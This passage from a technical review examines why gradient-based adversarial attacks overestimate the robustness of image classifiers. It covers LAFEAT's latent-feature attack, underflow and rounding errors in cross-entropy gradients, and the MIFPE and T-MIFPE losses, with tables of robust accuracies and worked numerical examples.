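This takes two extra gradient computations. With five in total, it left 4.82% robust accuracy, compared with 7.11% for ordinary PGD. A second method, based on the optimisation algorithm BFGS, left 3.60%, but it stores a matrix with a row and a column for every pixel value, which means more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Both methods help when the attack has few steps, but neither came close to the result of running 100 steps.

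Slow convergence can also lead to wrong conclusions about network design. When Lee and Chandrakasan removed weights from a large network and retrained it with weight decay, its robust accuracy rose by 3.5 points under the standard attack but by less than 0.4 points under attacks with all of their corrections. Someone using the standard attack could have concluded that smaller networks were more robust, when the extra training with weight decay had mainly slowed the attack down.

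Adversarially trained networks were among the least affected. With all the corrections applied, including the one for near-zero losses, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 65.58% to 64.82%. It fell from 7.50% to 2.25% on a network trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Lee and Chandrakasan show that a short attack can overestimate the robustness of ordinary networks, but the two obstacles they identify can't explain errors of 20 points or more on adversarially trained networks.

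### Evidence from other groups

Direct, independent tests of either explanation are hard to find, and the closest results concern related problems. The best support for imbalanced gradients comes from Adaptive Auto Attack, where successful starts sometimes began by raising the network's confidence in the correct class. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspected gradient masking, but imbalanced gradients would also explain this behavior, since they can require an attack to raise the correct-class logit before it succeeds.

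*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting, found a different failure on ResNet-20, a small network. Repeated attacks with cross-entropy failed on some images even when they could change every pixel by the full range. In one case, an attack with momentum left 16% robust accuracy instead of the expected zero. PGD without an effective limit broke all the networks that Ma and colleagues call imbalanced, so that kind of imbalance probably isn't the cause here. The result confirms that cross-entropy can make several attacks fail on the same network.

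*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that the gradient direction is much less stable along PGD's path on networks trained with reinforcement learning. If one step raises a pixel's value and the next lowers it, the attack can end up close to where it started after many steps. These gradients conflict across successive steps, whereas imbalanced gradients involve two loss terms that pull in opposite directions at the same step. Either problem could occur without the other, so the finding doesn't test Ma and colleagues' explanation.

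## Weaknesses in hidden layers: LAFEAT

All the losses described so far use the network's final logits. A classifier computes thousands of intermediate values, called latent features, before it produces those logits, and a white-box attacker can see all of them. Some researchers argue that attacks fail because they ignore these features, which could guide the search better than the output alone.

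### Attacking the features directly

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) split adversarially trained networks at a chosen layer into a first part h and a second part g, so that the classifier is g(h(x)). They then ran PGD on g to find a perturbation of the hidden features h(x), leaving the image x unchanged.

The usual ε applies to pixels, so they needed another limit for hidden features. They set it in proportion to the average, over the test images, of

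‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖∞

which is the largest change in any one hidden value when the image x is replaced by an adversarial version, x_adv. Under this limit, g was less robust than the whole network on every dataset they tried. Robustness generally fell with depth and then recovered somewhat in the last layers.

This comparison favours the attack on the hidden layer. The limit lets all hidden values change by the full amount in any combination, but the early layers can produce only some of those combinations from allowed images. The classifier can also be robust even if g is fragile. If h shrinks every perturbation to at most a tenth of its size and g amplifies it by at most 20, the whole network amplifies it by at most 2. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that a network is robust if its parts are, but that a robust network need not have robust parts.

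Their Latent Attack returns to the pixels. It first finds a perturbation of the hidden features that fools g, then looks for an allowed image whose features come as close as possible to the perturbed ones, and repeats both steps. It did about as well as PGD:

| Dataset | PGD | Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.52% (100 steps) | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.41% (10 steps) | 47.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% (10 steps) | 22.87% |

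The PGD runs on the last two datasets were short. On very similar networks, Kumari and colleagues found that running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 lowered robust accuracy by 0.93 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on CIFAR-100, which is more than the Latent Attack gained. These results show that hidden features can guide an attack, but not that they do so better than the output.

### Turning features into class scores

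In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) train a small extra classifier to predict the image's class from the network's hidden features. They then attack this classifier and the network's real output together, rather than choosing target values for the features.

Most of the networks they attack consist of residual blocks, groups of layers that add their result to their input. A block's output has many channels, each of which is a grid of values covering the image. The auxiliary classifier averages each grid to a single number and applies one linear layer:

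h(x) = pool(x) · φ + η

Here x is the block's output, pool(x) is the list of channel averages, and φ and η are the weights to learn. With 640 channels and ten classes, there are 640 × 10 + 10 = 6,410 weights.

Yu, Gao and Xu train these weights on the ordinary training set with cross-entropy until they converge. They keep the defended network fixed, including the running statistics in some of its layers, so the attack still tests the original classifier. Training on the images under attack made a negligible difference.

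The LAFEAT paper doesn't report how long it took to train the auxiliary classifiers, but a rough estimate suggests that training takes little computation compared with the attack. Going through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 100 times takes five million forward passes, while attacking 5,000 surviving images for 6,000 steps each takes 30 million gradient steps. During the attack itself, the auxiliary classifiers add at most 0.008% to the computation.

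Weighting every layer at once would require too large a search, so LAFEAT combines one hidden layer with the output. To choose the layer, Yu, Gao and Xu try each in turn, weighting it equally with the output, and keep the one that makes the network misclassify the most images. The best layer for most defences was the second-to-last residual block, so an evaluator can usually skip the search. One exception was a network trained with the prototype conformity loss, where the sixth block from the end worked best. They then try several weights for the chosen layer. They make both choices using the test images. This would be a mistake when training a classifier, but it is legitimate for an attack because anyone can check each adversarial example it finds.

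### A rescaled cross-entropy

LAFEAT also has its own loss, which is the cross-entropy of the logits after dividing them all by σ. Here σ is the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. After the division, the correct class always leads by exactly 1, so its probability is at most 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and the wrong classes share a weight of at least 0.27 in the gradient. For example, logits of 20, 10 and 0 have a lead of 10, so they become 2, 1 and 0, and the wrong classes get weights of 0.245 and 0.090 instead of almost nothing.

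Yu, Gao and Xu give two reasons for this design. It keeps the gradient from underflowing, a problem Yu later addressed with another loss, and it lets every class contribute, unlike the margin loss or the DLR. In practice, the contributions become very uneven when the network is close to a mistake. For example, logits of 2, 1.9 and 0 become 20, 19 and 0, which leaves the third class with almost no weight, so the attack follows nearly the same direction as it would with the margin loss.

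The attack has to treat σ as a constant when it computes the gradient, although the paper does not mention this. If it differentiated σ as well, the correct class's lead would stay at 1 no matter how the image changed, and with only two classes the gradient would be zero everywhere.

### The full attack

For one image, one hidden layer and a total of I steps, LAFEAT runs as follows. The weight w is the share given to the hidden layer. (The paper writes β for the hidden layer's share in its equations but for the output's share in its algorithm.)

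1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the output logits z_o and the auxiliary classifier's logits z_l, with their leads σ_o and σ_l.
3. If σ_o is zero or less, stop, because the attack has succeeded.
4. If σ_l is zero or less, the auxiliary classifier is already wrong, so set w to 0 for this step.
5. Combine the rescaled logits: z = (1 − w) · z_o/σ_o + w · z_l/σ_l.
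6. Let s be the sign of the gradient of the cross-entropy of z with respect to the image.
7. Set the step size to α = 2ε(1 − i/I), where i is the number of steps already taken.
8. Move a second point: μ_new = Π(μ + αs).
9. Move the image: x_new = Π(x + 0.75(μ_new − x) + 0.25(x − x_previous)).

The step size falls linearly. In a run of 100 steps, it is 2ε at first, ε after 50 steps and 0.02ε for the last step. Unlike Auto-PGD's, this schedule does not depend on whether the loss is rising. The momentum in step 9 comes from Auto-PGD, but Auto-PGD measures each new step from the current image, while LAFEAT measures it from μ. The printed algorithm starts μ at zero. Taken literally, this moves most pixels towards the bottom of the box on the first step whatever the gradient, so starting μ at the image makes more sense.

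In an invented example of one iteration, an image belongs to class A, the other classes are B and C, and w is 0.5. Halfway through a run of 100 steps, the output logits for A, B and C are 20, 10 and 0, and the auxiliary logits are 3, 2 and 2. A leads by 10 and 1, so both classifiers are still correct. Rescaling gives 2, 1, 0 and 3, 2, 2, which average to 2.5, 1.5, 1. The softmax of these combined logits gives B a weight of about 0.231 and C a weight of about 0.140.

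For one pixel, suppose the derivatives are:

| | B minus A | C minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | −4 | −2 |
| Auxiliary logits | +1 | +0.6 |

LAFEAT divides the output's derivatives by 10 and the auxiliary ones by 1, then halves both. For B this gives −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and for C it gives −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. The pixel's gradient is 0.231 × 0.3 + 0.140 × 0.2, or about 0.10, so the attack should raise the pixel's value. An attack on the output alone would have lowered it. Without the rescaling, the combined attack would have lowered it too, because the output's larger derivatives would have outweighed the auxiliary ones.

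Suppose that ε is 0.03 and the pixel was originally 0.50, so it can range from 0.47 to 0.53. The pixel is now at 0.49, up from 0.48 one step ago, and μ is also at 0.49. The step size is ε, so μ moves to 0.52. The pixel moves to 0.49 + 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.515.

After the untargeted runs, LAFEAT targets each wrong class in turn. For a target class k, it minimizes the cross-entropy of the rescaled logits with k as the label. It stops attacking an image as soon as one run succeeds.

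### Results against AutoAttack

Yu, Gao and Xu tested 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, mostly at ε = 8/255, and took AutoAttack's results from its public repository. The main version of LAFEAT used 100 steps, six weights and ten objectives (one untargeted and nine targeted), which makes at most 6,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 24 networks. These are the eight largest differences, with robust accuracies in per cent:

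| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | Difference from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 | 2.26 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13 | 36.45 | 35.24 | 1.21 |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 | 1.13 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.93 | 34.22 | 33.39 | 0.83 |
| Feature scattering | 69.01 | 36.64 | 36.02 | 0.62 |
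| Neural level sets | 79.83 | 40.22 | 39.81 | 0.41 |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.29 | 40.21 | 39.84 | 0.37 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 19.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

On the other 16 networks, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.17 points. For example, TRADES's robust accuracy went from 53.08% to 52.98%, a difference of ten images out of 10,000. A much longer version of the attack, with up to 100,000 steps per image, lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.10 points on any network. LAFEAT had found either nearly all the adversarial examples that exist or nearly all that this kind of search can find.

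Yu, Gao and Xu describe LAFEAT as needing less computation than AutoAttack, because they count at most 6,000 forward passes per image for LAFEAT and 8,300 for AutoAttack. But every LAFEAT step is a gradient step, which by the usual rule of thumb takes three times as much computation as one of AutoAttack's Square Attack queries. On that basis, an image that survives LAFEAT requires the equivalent of 18,000 forward passes, compared with about 10,700 for AutoAttack with Croce and Hein's published settings.

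LAFEAT's speed advantage is clearer on images that can be successfully attacked. On four networks, Yu, Gao and Xu compared untargeted LAFEAT with ten 100-step runs of Auto-PGD using the DLR loss. LAFEAT beat Auto-PGD's final result after 4 steps on neural level sets, 15 on TRADES, 25 on a network trained with extra unlabelled images, and 160 on prototype conformity.

They also attacked networks after a method called HYDRA had removed most of their weights. The published robust accuracies, measured using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, were 3.26 points higher than LAFEAT's for the full network and 4.57 points higher for a network with 99% of its weights removed. PGD therefore slightly understated how much robustness the networks lost through compression, as Lee and Chandrakasan had found with a different pruning method.

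### Separating the latent features from the rest

LAFEAT differs from PGD in its latent features, loss, step-size schedule, multiple targets and momentum. Yu, Gao and Xu tried all 16 combinations of the first four on 14 defences and counted how often each combination beat AutoAttack:

| Other changes in use | Without latent features | With latent features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| New loss | 0 | 4 |
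| Schedule | 1 | 5 |
| Multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| New loss and schedule | 5 | 8 |
| New loss and multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule and multiple targets | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Latent features help in every row, by three to five defences. The new loss and the schedule barely help separately but help a lot together. Removing latent features weakens the complete attack least, leaving nine wins, compared with eight without multiple targets and seven without either the loss or the schedule.

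Yet Yu, Gao and Xu conclude that latent features matter most, because adding them to any combination lowered average robust accuracy more than adding anything else did. Both results can be true, because a large fall on a few networks can dominate an average, while a win by a single image adds as much to a count as a win by two points.

Neither measure fully isolates the effect of the latent features. Adding them also adds the search over weights, which gives the attack several runs at each image. The paper does not report giving the other versions the same number of runs, so some of the gain may come from the extra runs. The comparison did not include momentum, so its contribution is unknown.

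A smaller experiment separates the effect of the latent features from that of LAFEAT's other changes, for one WideResNet with standard adversarial training. The network's robust accuracy was 47.06% under 100-step PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without latent features and 41.05% with them. The other changes therefore lowered accuracy by 5.85 points, and the latent features lowered it by a further 0.16. The latent features may well have a larger effect on unusual defences such as adversarial interpolation, but the paper doesn't give an equivalent breakdown for those.

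### Cause of failure or better direction

Yu, Gao and Xu draw the broad conclusion from these results that robustness depends on a network's hidden components and that evaluators should stop treating the network as a whole. They suspect that PGD fails on some defences because it treats the network this way.

LAFEAT's best evidence comes from tests on seven defences that had reported high robustness against PGD. Each test ran 100 steps of PGD against the auxiliary classifier of one residual block, ignoring the network's real output, then checked whether the resulting images fooled that output. They often did, even on networks that had resisted PGD on the output. Both attacks used the same search method, so the difference must come from the objective being maximized.

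It doesn't follow that the hidden layers were the weak point. PGD on the output already uses them, because the chain rule carries the gradient back through every layer:

gradient for the pixels = (effect of the pixels on the features) × (effect of the features on the loss)

An attack on the auxiliary classifier keeps the first factor but replaces the second, differentiating one linear layer instead of the network's remaining blocks. This resembles BPDA, which replaces a troublesome operation with a simpler one on the backward pass. If this replacement strengthens the attack, the original gradient was probably misleading somewhere after the chosen layer, which could happen even if the features were not unusually fragile.

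The auxiliary classifier is also trained differently, on ordinary labels with standard cross-entropy, so its logits don't inherit the effects of the defence's training on the final logits. Two of the seven defences, adversarial interpolation and feature scattering, use label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues blame for unbalancing the margin loss. A simple control would be to train a new final layer on the defended network's last features and attack that instead. If this worked equally well, the benefit would come from the newly trained logits and not from using hidden layers. Yu, Gao and Xu don't report such a test, but their finding that the second-to-last block usually works best leaves this explanation open, since little of the network comes after that block.

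The comparison with AutoAttack is harder to reconcile with their view. AutoAttack uses only the final logits, yet on the eight defences in the table above it accounts for 95% to 99% of the fall from PGD's figure to LAFEAT's. An attack could therefore overcome most of what made PGD fail on these networks without using the hidden layers.

Yu, Gao and Xu trained a second WideResNet in which the auxiliary classifiers received adversarial training along with the output. If vulnerable features caused PGD's overestimate, strengthening them should have reduced that overestimate. The gap between robust accuracy under PGD and under LAFEAT barely changed, from 6.01 points to 5.91. Robust accuracy under LAFEAT rose from 41.05% to 41.26%, while accuracy on clean images rose by four points. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the training may not have strengthened the features much.

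Kumari and colleagues had reported a far larger benefit from a related method, latent adversarial training, which perturbs the hidden features while fine-tuning the network. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.19% to 53.04%. PGD can overestimate robustness by more than this gain, so the improvement needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack.

Ordinary attacks disturb hidden layers too. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) compared the features of clean and attacked images and found that they already differed before the last convolutional layer. It used one pre-trained network per architecture, none designed to be robust, so it can't show what happens inside a defended network. But its finding is consistent with the simpler interpretation that disturbed features are part of how an attack succeeds, and that LAFEAT's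 auxiliary classifiers mainly give the search a better direction.

### Other attacks through latent features

*LADDER* (2022) also uses a latent-feature attack in the white-box setting, but mainly to train classifiers. Its training raised accuracy under its own attack by 28.54, 31.56 and 5.95 points on three datasets. A classifier trained against an attack should resist that attack, so these gains are weak evidence of its true robustness.

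*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise perturbs hidden features during training and then tests the network with other attacks. When used to fine-tune an ImageNet classifier for one epoch, its method gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks than ordinary adversarial training. This is evidence that perturbing features can be useful in training, but not that it measures robustness more accurately.

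Several other attacks described as "latent" have different aims. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes LatentPoison and AdvGAN++, which use generative models to create adversarial images by altering a latent representation. It also describes Feature Space Perturbations, which moves an image's features towards those of a target class so that the image will fool other networks as well. A black-box attacker needs adversarial examples that transfer in this way, but an evaluator with white-box access doesn't. An attack that gives up some success on the network being evaluated to transfer better would overestimate that network's robust accuracy.

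## Errors of computer arithmetic in the gradient

LAFEAT divides the logits by the correct class's lead, partly to stop the gradient from underflowing. Two of its three designers, Yu and Xu, later argued in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023) that floating-point errors are a fundamental reason why gradient-based attacks overestimate robustness. These errors arise because a computer stores only a limited number of digits. On this view, an attack can fail because the computed gradient differs from the one that the formula defines.

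### Underflow and rounding

A floating-point number is a string of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Single precision, the 32-bit format that most neural-network software uses by default, keeps 24 digits. Half precision keeps 11 digits in 16 bits, and double precision keeps 53 in 64 bits.

Nearly every operation rounds its result, because the exact value usually has more digits than the format can hold. Just above 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so the computer stores 1.00000001 as 1. Underflow occurs when a number is too small for the format and the computer rounds it to zero. The smallest positive number in single precision is 2^−149, or about 1.4 × 10^−45.

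The softmax function invites both errors because it takes exponentials. Software normally subtracts the largest logit from all the others first, which doesn't change the probabilities. The leading class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum and the runner-up contributes exp(−Δ), where Δ is the logit gap, the difference between the largest and second-largest logits. Yu and Xu give a threshold λ for each format, above which exp(−Δ) underflows:

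| Format | Smallest positive number | Threshold λ |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 2^−24 | 16.64 |
| Single precision | 2^−149 | 103.28 |
| Double precision | 2^−1074 | 744.44 |

Each threshold is minus the natural logarithm of the smallest number. (A computer that rounds to the nearest number keeps anything above half of the smallest one, which raises each threshold by about 0.69.)

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit of 130 and the wrong class a logit of 10. In exact arithmetic, this gap of 120 gives the wrong class a probability of about 8 × 10^−53, which rounds to zero in single precision. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to this probability, so it is also zero, and PGD can't move the image.

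Dividing both logits by 120 reduces the gap to 1. The wrong class's probability becomes

e^(−1) / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.269

and the gradient returns. With two classes, the division doesn't change the direction of the exact gradient, so any improvement in the attack must come from the arithmetic.

Rounding can make the gradient wrong at much smaller gaps. Standard software computes the cross-entropy gradient for the correct class's logit as that class's probability minus 1. At a gap of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10^−9, which single precision can store, but the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The subtraction then gives zero, so the attack still uses the gradient for raising the wrong class's logit but has none for lowering the correct one.

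### Defensive distillation

Underflow first attracted attention through defensive distillation. This defence trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, and divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not at test time. Producing confident outputs despite the division requires larger logits, so training increases them roughly in proportion to the temperature.

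*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that distillation shrank the gradients that attacks use by factors of up to 10^30, and interpreted this as lower sensitivity to input changes. A larger logit gap can shrink the gradients by the same amount without changing sensitivity. Increasing a large gap by 69 multiplies the wrong class's probability by exp(−69), or about 10^−30.

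Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. They then modified an attack that changes a few pixels at a time to reach a chosen wrong class. The defence had cut that attack's success rate to 0.45%. The modified attack used the gradient of the probabilities instead of the logits, and divided the logits by 100 to keep this gradient from vanishing. Against the distilled network, it succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45.

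Underflow explains only some of the failures against distillation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner examined the older attacks separately. Several had gradients that 32-bit arithmetic rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by the temperature was enough to fix one of these, which was based on an optimisation method called L-BFGS. The pixel-changing attack had originally used the logits themselves, so it had no exponentials to underflow. It failed because it treated a change in the logit of a very unlikely class as just as important as a change in the logit of a likely one, and larger logits made this fault worse.

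The fast gradient sign method also had zero gradients at first. Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the logits by the temperature. This made some other attacks succeed, but the defence still resisted the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which optimises a difference of logits, succeeded on every image against defensively distilled networks. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured how far images were from their adversarial examples. The correlation between distance and temperature was −0.05, so raising the temperature did not actually make the networks more robust. In the original evaluation of defensive distillation, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had reduced the success rate of the attack used there from 91% to 0.5%.

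### Rescaling the neural level sets network

Croce and Hein provide the most direct evidence of underflow in a more recent defence, the neural level sets network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classifies 81.30% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack.

To find out why cross-entropy did so badly, Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and each time attacked 1,000 images with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits was enough to make PGD's estimate of robust accuracy much more realistic.

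Yu and Xu's plot of the logit gaps on this network shows why the divisor has to be so large. The gaps run to about 25,000, and most are above the single-precision threshold of 103.28. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 leaves 1,000, which is still well above the threshold. Dividing it by 100 leaves 100, just under the threshold, and dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10.

With ten classes, the division also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in the gradient. But without the division there was hardly any gradient to reweight, so the comparison is still convincing evidence of underflow.

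### Relative error and the scaled gap

Many other networks have gaps too small to cause underflow in single precision. Yu and Xu found gaps below about 1 on a network trained with hypersphere embedding, a method that keeps the logits small, and up to about 10 on one trained with TRADES. PGD with cross-entropy still overestimates the robustness of both. Yu and Xu concluded on a conference slide that underflow "can not explain all cases".

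They attribute much of the remaining overestimation to rounding, which they measure by the relative error:

relative error = |computed gradient − exact gradient| / |exact gradient|

If underflow turns a nonzero gradient into zero, the relative error is 100%.

The gap changes at every step of an attack, so Yu and Xu begin with a single step. They keep the image and the gradients of its logits fixed and multiply the logits by c = T/Δ, which makes the gap equal to T. (Here T is the scaled gap, not the temperature.) With two classes, the gradient is

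c · p_2 · ∇(z_2 − z_1), where p_2 = 1/(1 + e^T)

Class 1 is the correct class, and only the factor c · p_2 depends on T. In half precision, the relative error was 100% when T was above 16.64 and much smaller below that. The error was smallest when T was about 1 and rose as T approached zero.

Yu and Xu then ran a full attack with T held fixed. At every step, the attack rescales the logits so that their gap is exactly T, then computes the gradient. They attacked TRADES for 100 steps in half precision, using many values of T. When T is above the threshold, the perturbation is zero and the measured robust accuracy equals the accuracy on clean images. Below the threshold, robust accuracy and the share of zero entries in the perturbation both followed much the same curve as the relative error, and robust accuracy was lowest near T = 1.

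The similarity between the curves supports the rounding explanation, but it is only a correlation. With ten classes, T also controls how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so the attack's success could depend on T even without rounding errors.

Yu and Xu also tracked the correct class's lead during single-precision attacks on TRADES. They chose images on which PGD failed with cross-entropy but succeeded with their own loss. With cross-entropy, the lead fell almost to zero in the first few steps and then stayed positive. With their loss, it kept falling and became negative. They suggest that rounding error increases near the decision boundary, where the lead is small, and stops the attack from crossing. But because they selected the images by outcome, the lead had to end positive with cross-entropy and negative with their loss. Rounding is only one possible reason the cross-entropy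 attack stalled.

### The MIFPE loss

Yu and Xu call their loss MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It is the cross-entropy of rescaled logits:

MIFPE = CE(T · z/Δ, y), with T = 1

The attack recalculates Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. Targeted attacks minimise the loss for the target class, as in LAFEAT.

For example, logits of 150, 30 and 0 become 1.25, 0.25 and 0. If the first class is correct, the two wrong classes get weights of about 0.222 and 0.173, whereas ordinary cross-entropy in single precision would give them zero.

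MIFPE is the same as LAFEAT's loss as long as the classifier is right, because the logit gap is then the correct class's lead. The new contributions were the explanation and a much larger test of the loss without latent features.

That test covered 40 networks. Yu and Xu ran PGD for 100 steps with each loss, using the same momentum and a step size that fell linearly from 2ε. These are some of the robust accuracies in per cent. The last column holds the best results from RobustBench:

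| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Neural level sets, MNIST | 99.28 | 94.68 | 95.09 | 94.67 | 90.85 |
| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
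| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.35 | 28.86 |
| Robustness library, ImageNet | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 29.60 | 29.22 |
| Decoupled direction and norm, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 66.56 | 67.00 | 67.02 | 66.48 | 66.44 |

MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than the other three losses on all 40 networks. On the 19 CIFAR-10 networks tested against ℓ∞ perturbations, it came within 0.6 points of the best known result every time, which is impressive for a single 100-step attack. (For one further ImageNet network, the paper prints a best result of 18.95%, well below MIFPE's 25.40%. The same figure appears for a CIFAR-100 network in the row above that part of the table, so it is probably a copying error.)

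The neural level sets results distinguish the effect of underflow from that of rounding. On CIFAR-10, MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 39 points compared with cross-entropy, but the margin loss matched it to within one image in 10,000. The margin loss contains no exponentials and can't underflow in this way, so avoiding underflow doesn't require MIFPE. GAMA-PGD, an earlier attack whose loss uses the softmax probabilities, left the network with 79.69% robust accuracy, as one would expect if underflow was the problem.

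On the other 18 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ test, MIFPE beat the best of the three older losses by 0.42 to 2.18 points. These gains are useful but far smaller than the effect of underflow on neural level sets, and rounding might account for only part of them.

MIFPE was less successful on MNIST. It left the neural level sets network with 94.67% robust accuracy, nearly four percentage points above the lowest known result. Croce and Hein had obtained that result almost entirely with Square Attack, which lowered accuracy to 90.86% without using gradients. Something other than a vanishing softmax must therefore have obstructed the gradient-based attacks on this network.

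Yu and Xu also added MIFPE to existing attacks on the CIFAR-10 version of neural level sets. One gradient step with MIFPE reduced robust accuracy to 49.76%, while 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 79.79%. MIFPE improved AutoAttack much less, lowering robust accuracy from 40.22% to 39.89%, because most of AutoAttack's components already avoided the problem.

On TRADES, they tested whether the gain depended on the search method. Plain PGD left 55.46% with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE. Adding momentum and the shrinking step size lowered these figures by only 0.25 and 0.20 points, so nearly all of the difference came from the loss. (The captions of the tables with these two experiments appear to be swapped. The figures labelled TRADES match neural level sets in the main results, and the reverse.)

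Yu and Xu call the relative error a critical factor in overestimation but accept that it is not the only one. They also report that higher precision did not solve the problem on TRADES, and that attacks using more of the logits did better.

### Four cases and the best scale

Yu and Xu had chosen T = 1 by experiment. In 2025, Yu and colleagues tried to derive the best value from a theory of the error. They call the scaled gap t and divide attacks into four cases, according to whether the attack has a target class and whether it has already succeeded. In each case, they pick out a factor that multiplies an important part of the gradient, and choose t to make this factor as large as possible:

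| Attack | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | c(1 − p_1) | c · p_1 |
| Targeted | c(p_1 − p_target) | c(1 − p_1) |

Here c = t/Δ, and p_1 is the probability of the leading class after rescaling. The factor c(1 − p_1) first rises and then falls as t increases, so it has a maximum. The other two factors keep rising. For them, Yu and colleagues increase t until a further increase would make the probability of class k underflow:

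t* = max(1, λ(z_1 − z_2)/(z_1 − z_k))

In this formula, z_1 and z_2 are the two largest logits. Class k is the correct class in an untargeted attack and the target class in a targeted one.

Suppose the leading class has a logit of 3.8, the runner-up 3.6 and the target 1.7. In single precision, t* is 103.28 × 0.2/2.1, or about 9.8. At this scale the leading class has nearly all the probability, so the attack follows almost exactly the gradient of z_target − z_1, and the loss is very similar to a targeted margin loss.

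An evaluator who needs only one success per image can ignore underflow after an attack succeeds, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Before success, underflow isn't a serious threat to a targeted attack either. When the target's probability is close to zero, cross-entropy gives its logit a weight close to 1, so the gradient doesn't vanish. In an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, however, underflow can stop the search.

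With two classes, the best scale for this case is easy to derive. The wrong class's probability is 1 − p_1 = 1/(1 + e^t), and Δ is fixed, so the problem is to maximise

t/(1 + e^t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + e^t = t · e^t, which is the same as

t = 1 + e^(−t)

The solution is about 1.28. With ten classes and all nine wrong logits tied, the function to maximise is 9t/(9 + e^t). The condition becomes t = 1 + 9e^(−t), whose solution is about 2.10.

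Most images match neither of these two extremes because the wrong classes have unequal logits. In one of Yu and colleagues' ten-class examples, the three largest logits are 3.8, 3.6 and 2.5. The third is so far below the first, compared with the gap of 0.2 between the first two, that the best t is about 1.27, almost the same as with two classes. The best t can also be less than 1. It is about 0.79 if one wrong class has a logit Δ below the largest and the other eight have logits 4Δ below the largest.

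Yu and colleagues give a general formula for this case:

t* = Δ · B(B − 1)/(−S)

B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_1)) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_1. With two classes, the right-hand side reduces to 1 + e^(−t), so the formula agrees with the direct derivation. But B and S depend on t, so t* is on both sides and the attack has to solve an equation to find it. The paper's proof leaves out this dependence when it describes a function containing B and S as linear in t.

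The oversight would matter to anyone who used the formula as printed. Substituting the values of B and S at t = 1 gives 1.37 for two classes, close to the correct 1.28, but 4.31 for nine tied wrong classes, about twice the correct value. The factor c(1 − p_1) is then smaller than if t had stayed at 1.

With two classes, even a correct solution improves the factor only slightly. If Δ is 1, the factor is 0.269 at t = 1 and 0.278 at the best t, about 3.5% higher. With nine tied wrong classes, it rises more, from 0.77 to 1.10.

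### T-MIFPE in practice

The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, uses a new t* at every step. Yu and colleagues compared it with MIFPE on 30 networks, again using PGD with 100 steps. T-MIFPE gave lower robust accuracy on 22 networks, the same on six and slightly higher accuracy on the two ImageNet networks. The largest clear improvement was 0.19 points, or 19 images in 10,000, on a network trained with max-margin adversarial training. Most of the improvements were no more than 0.03 points.

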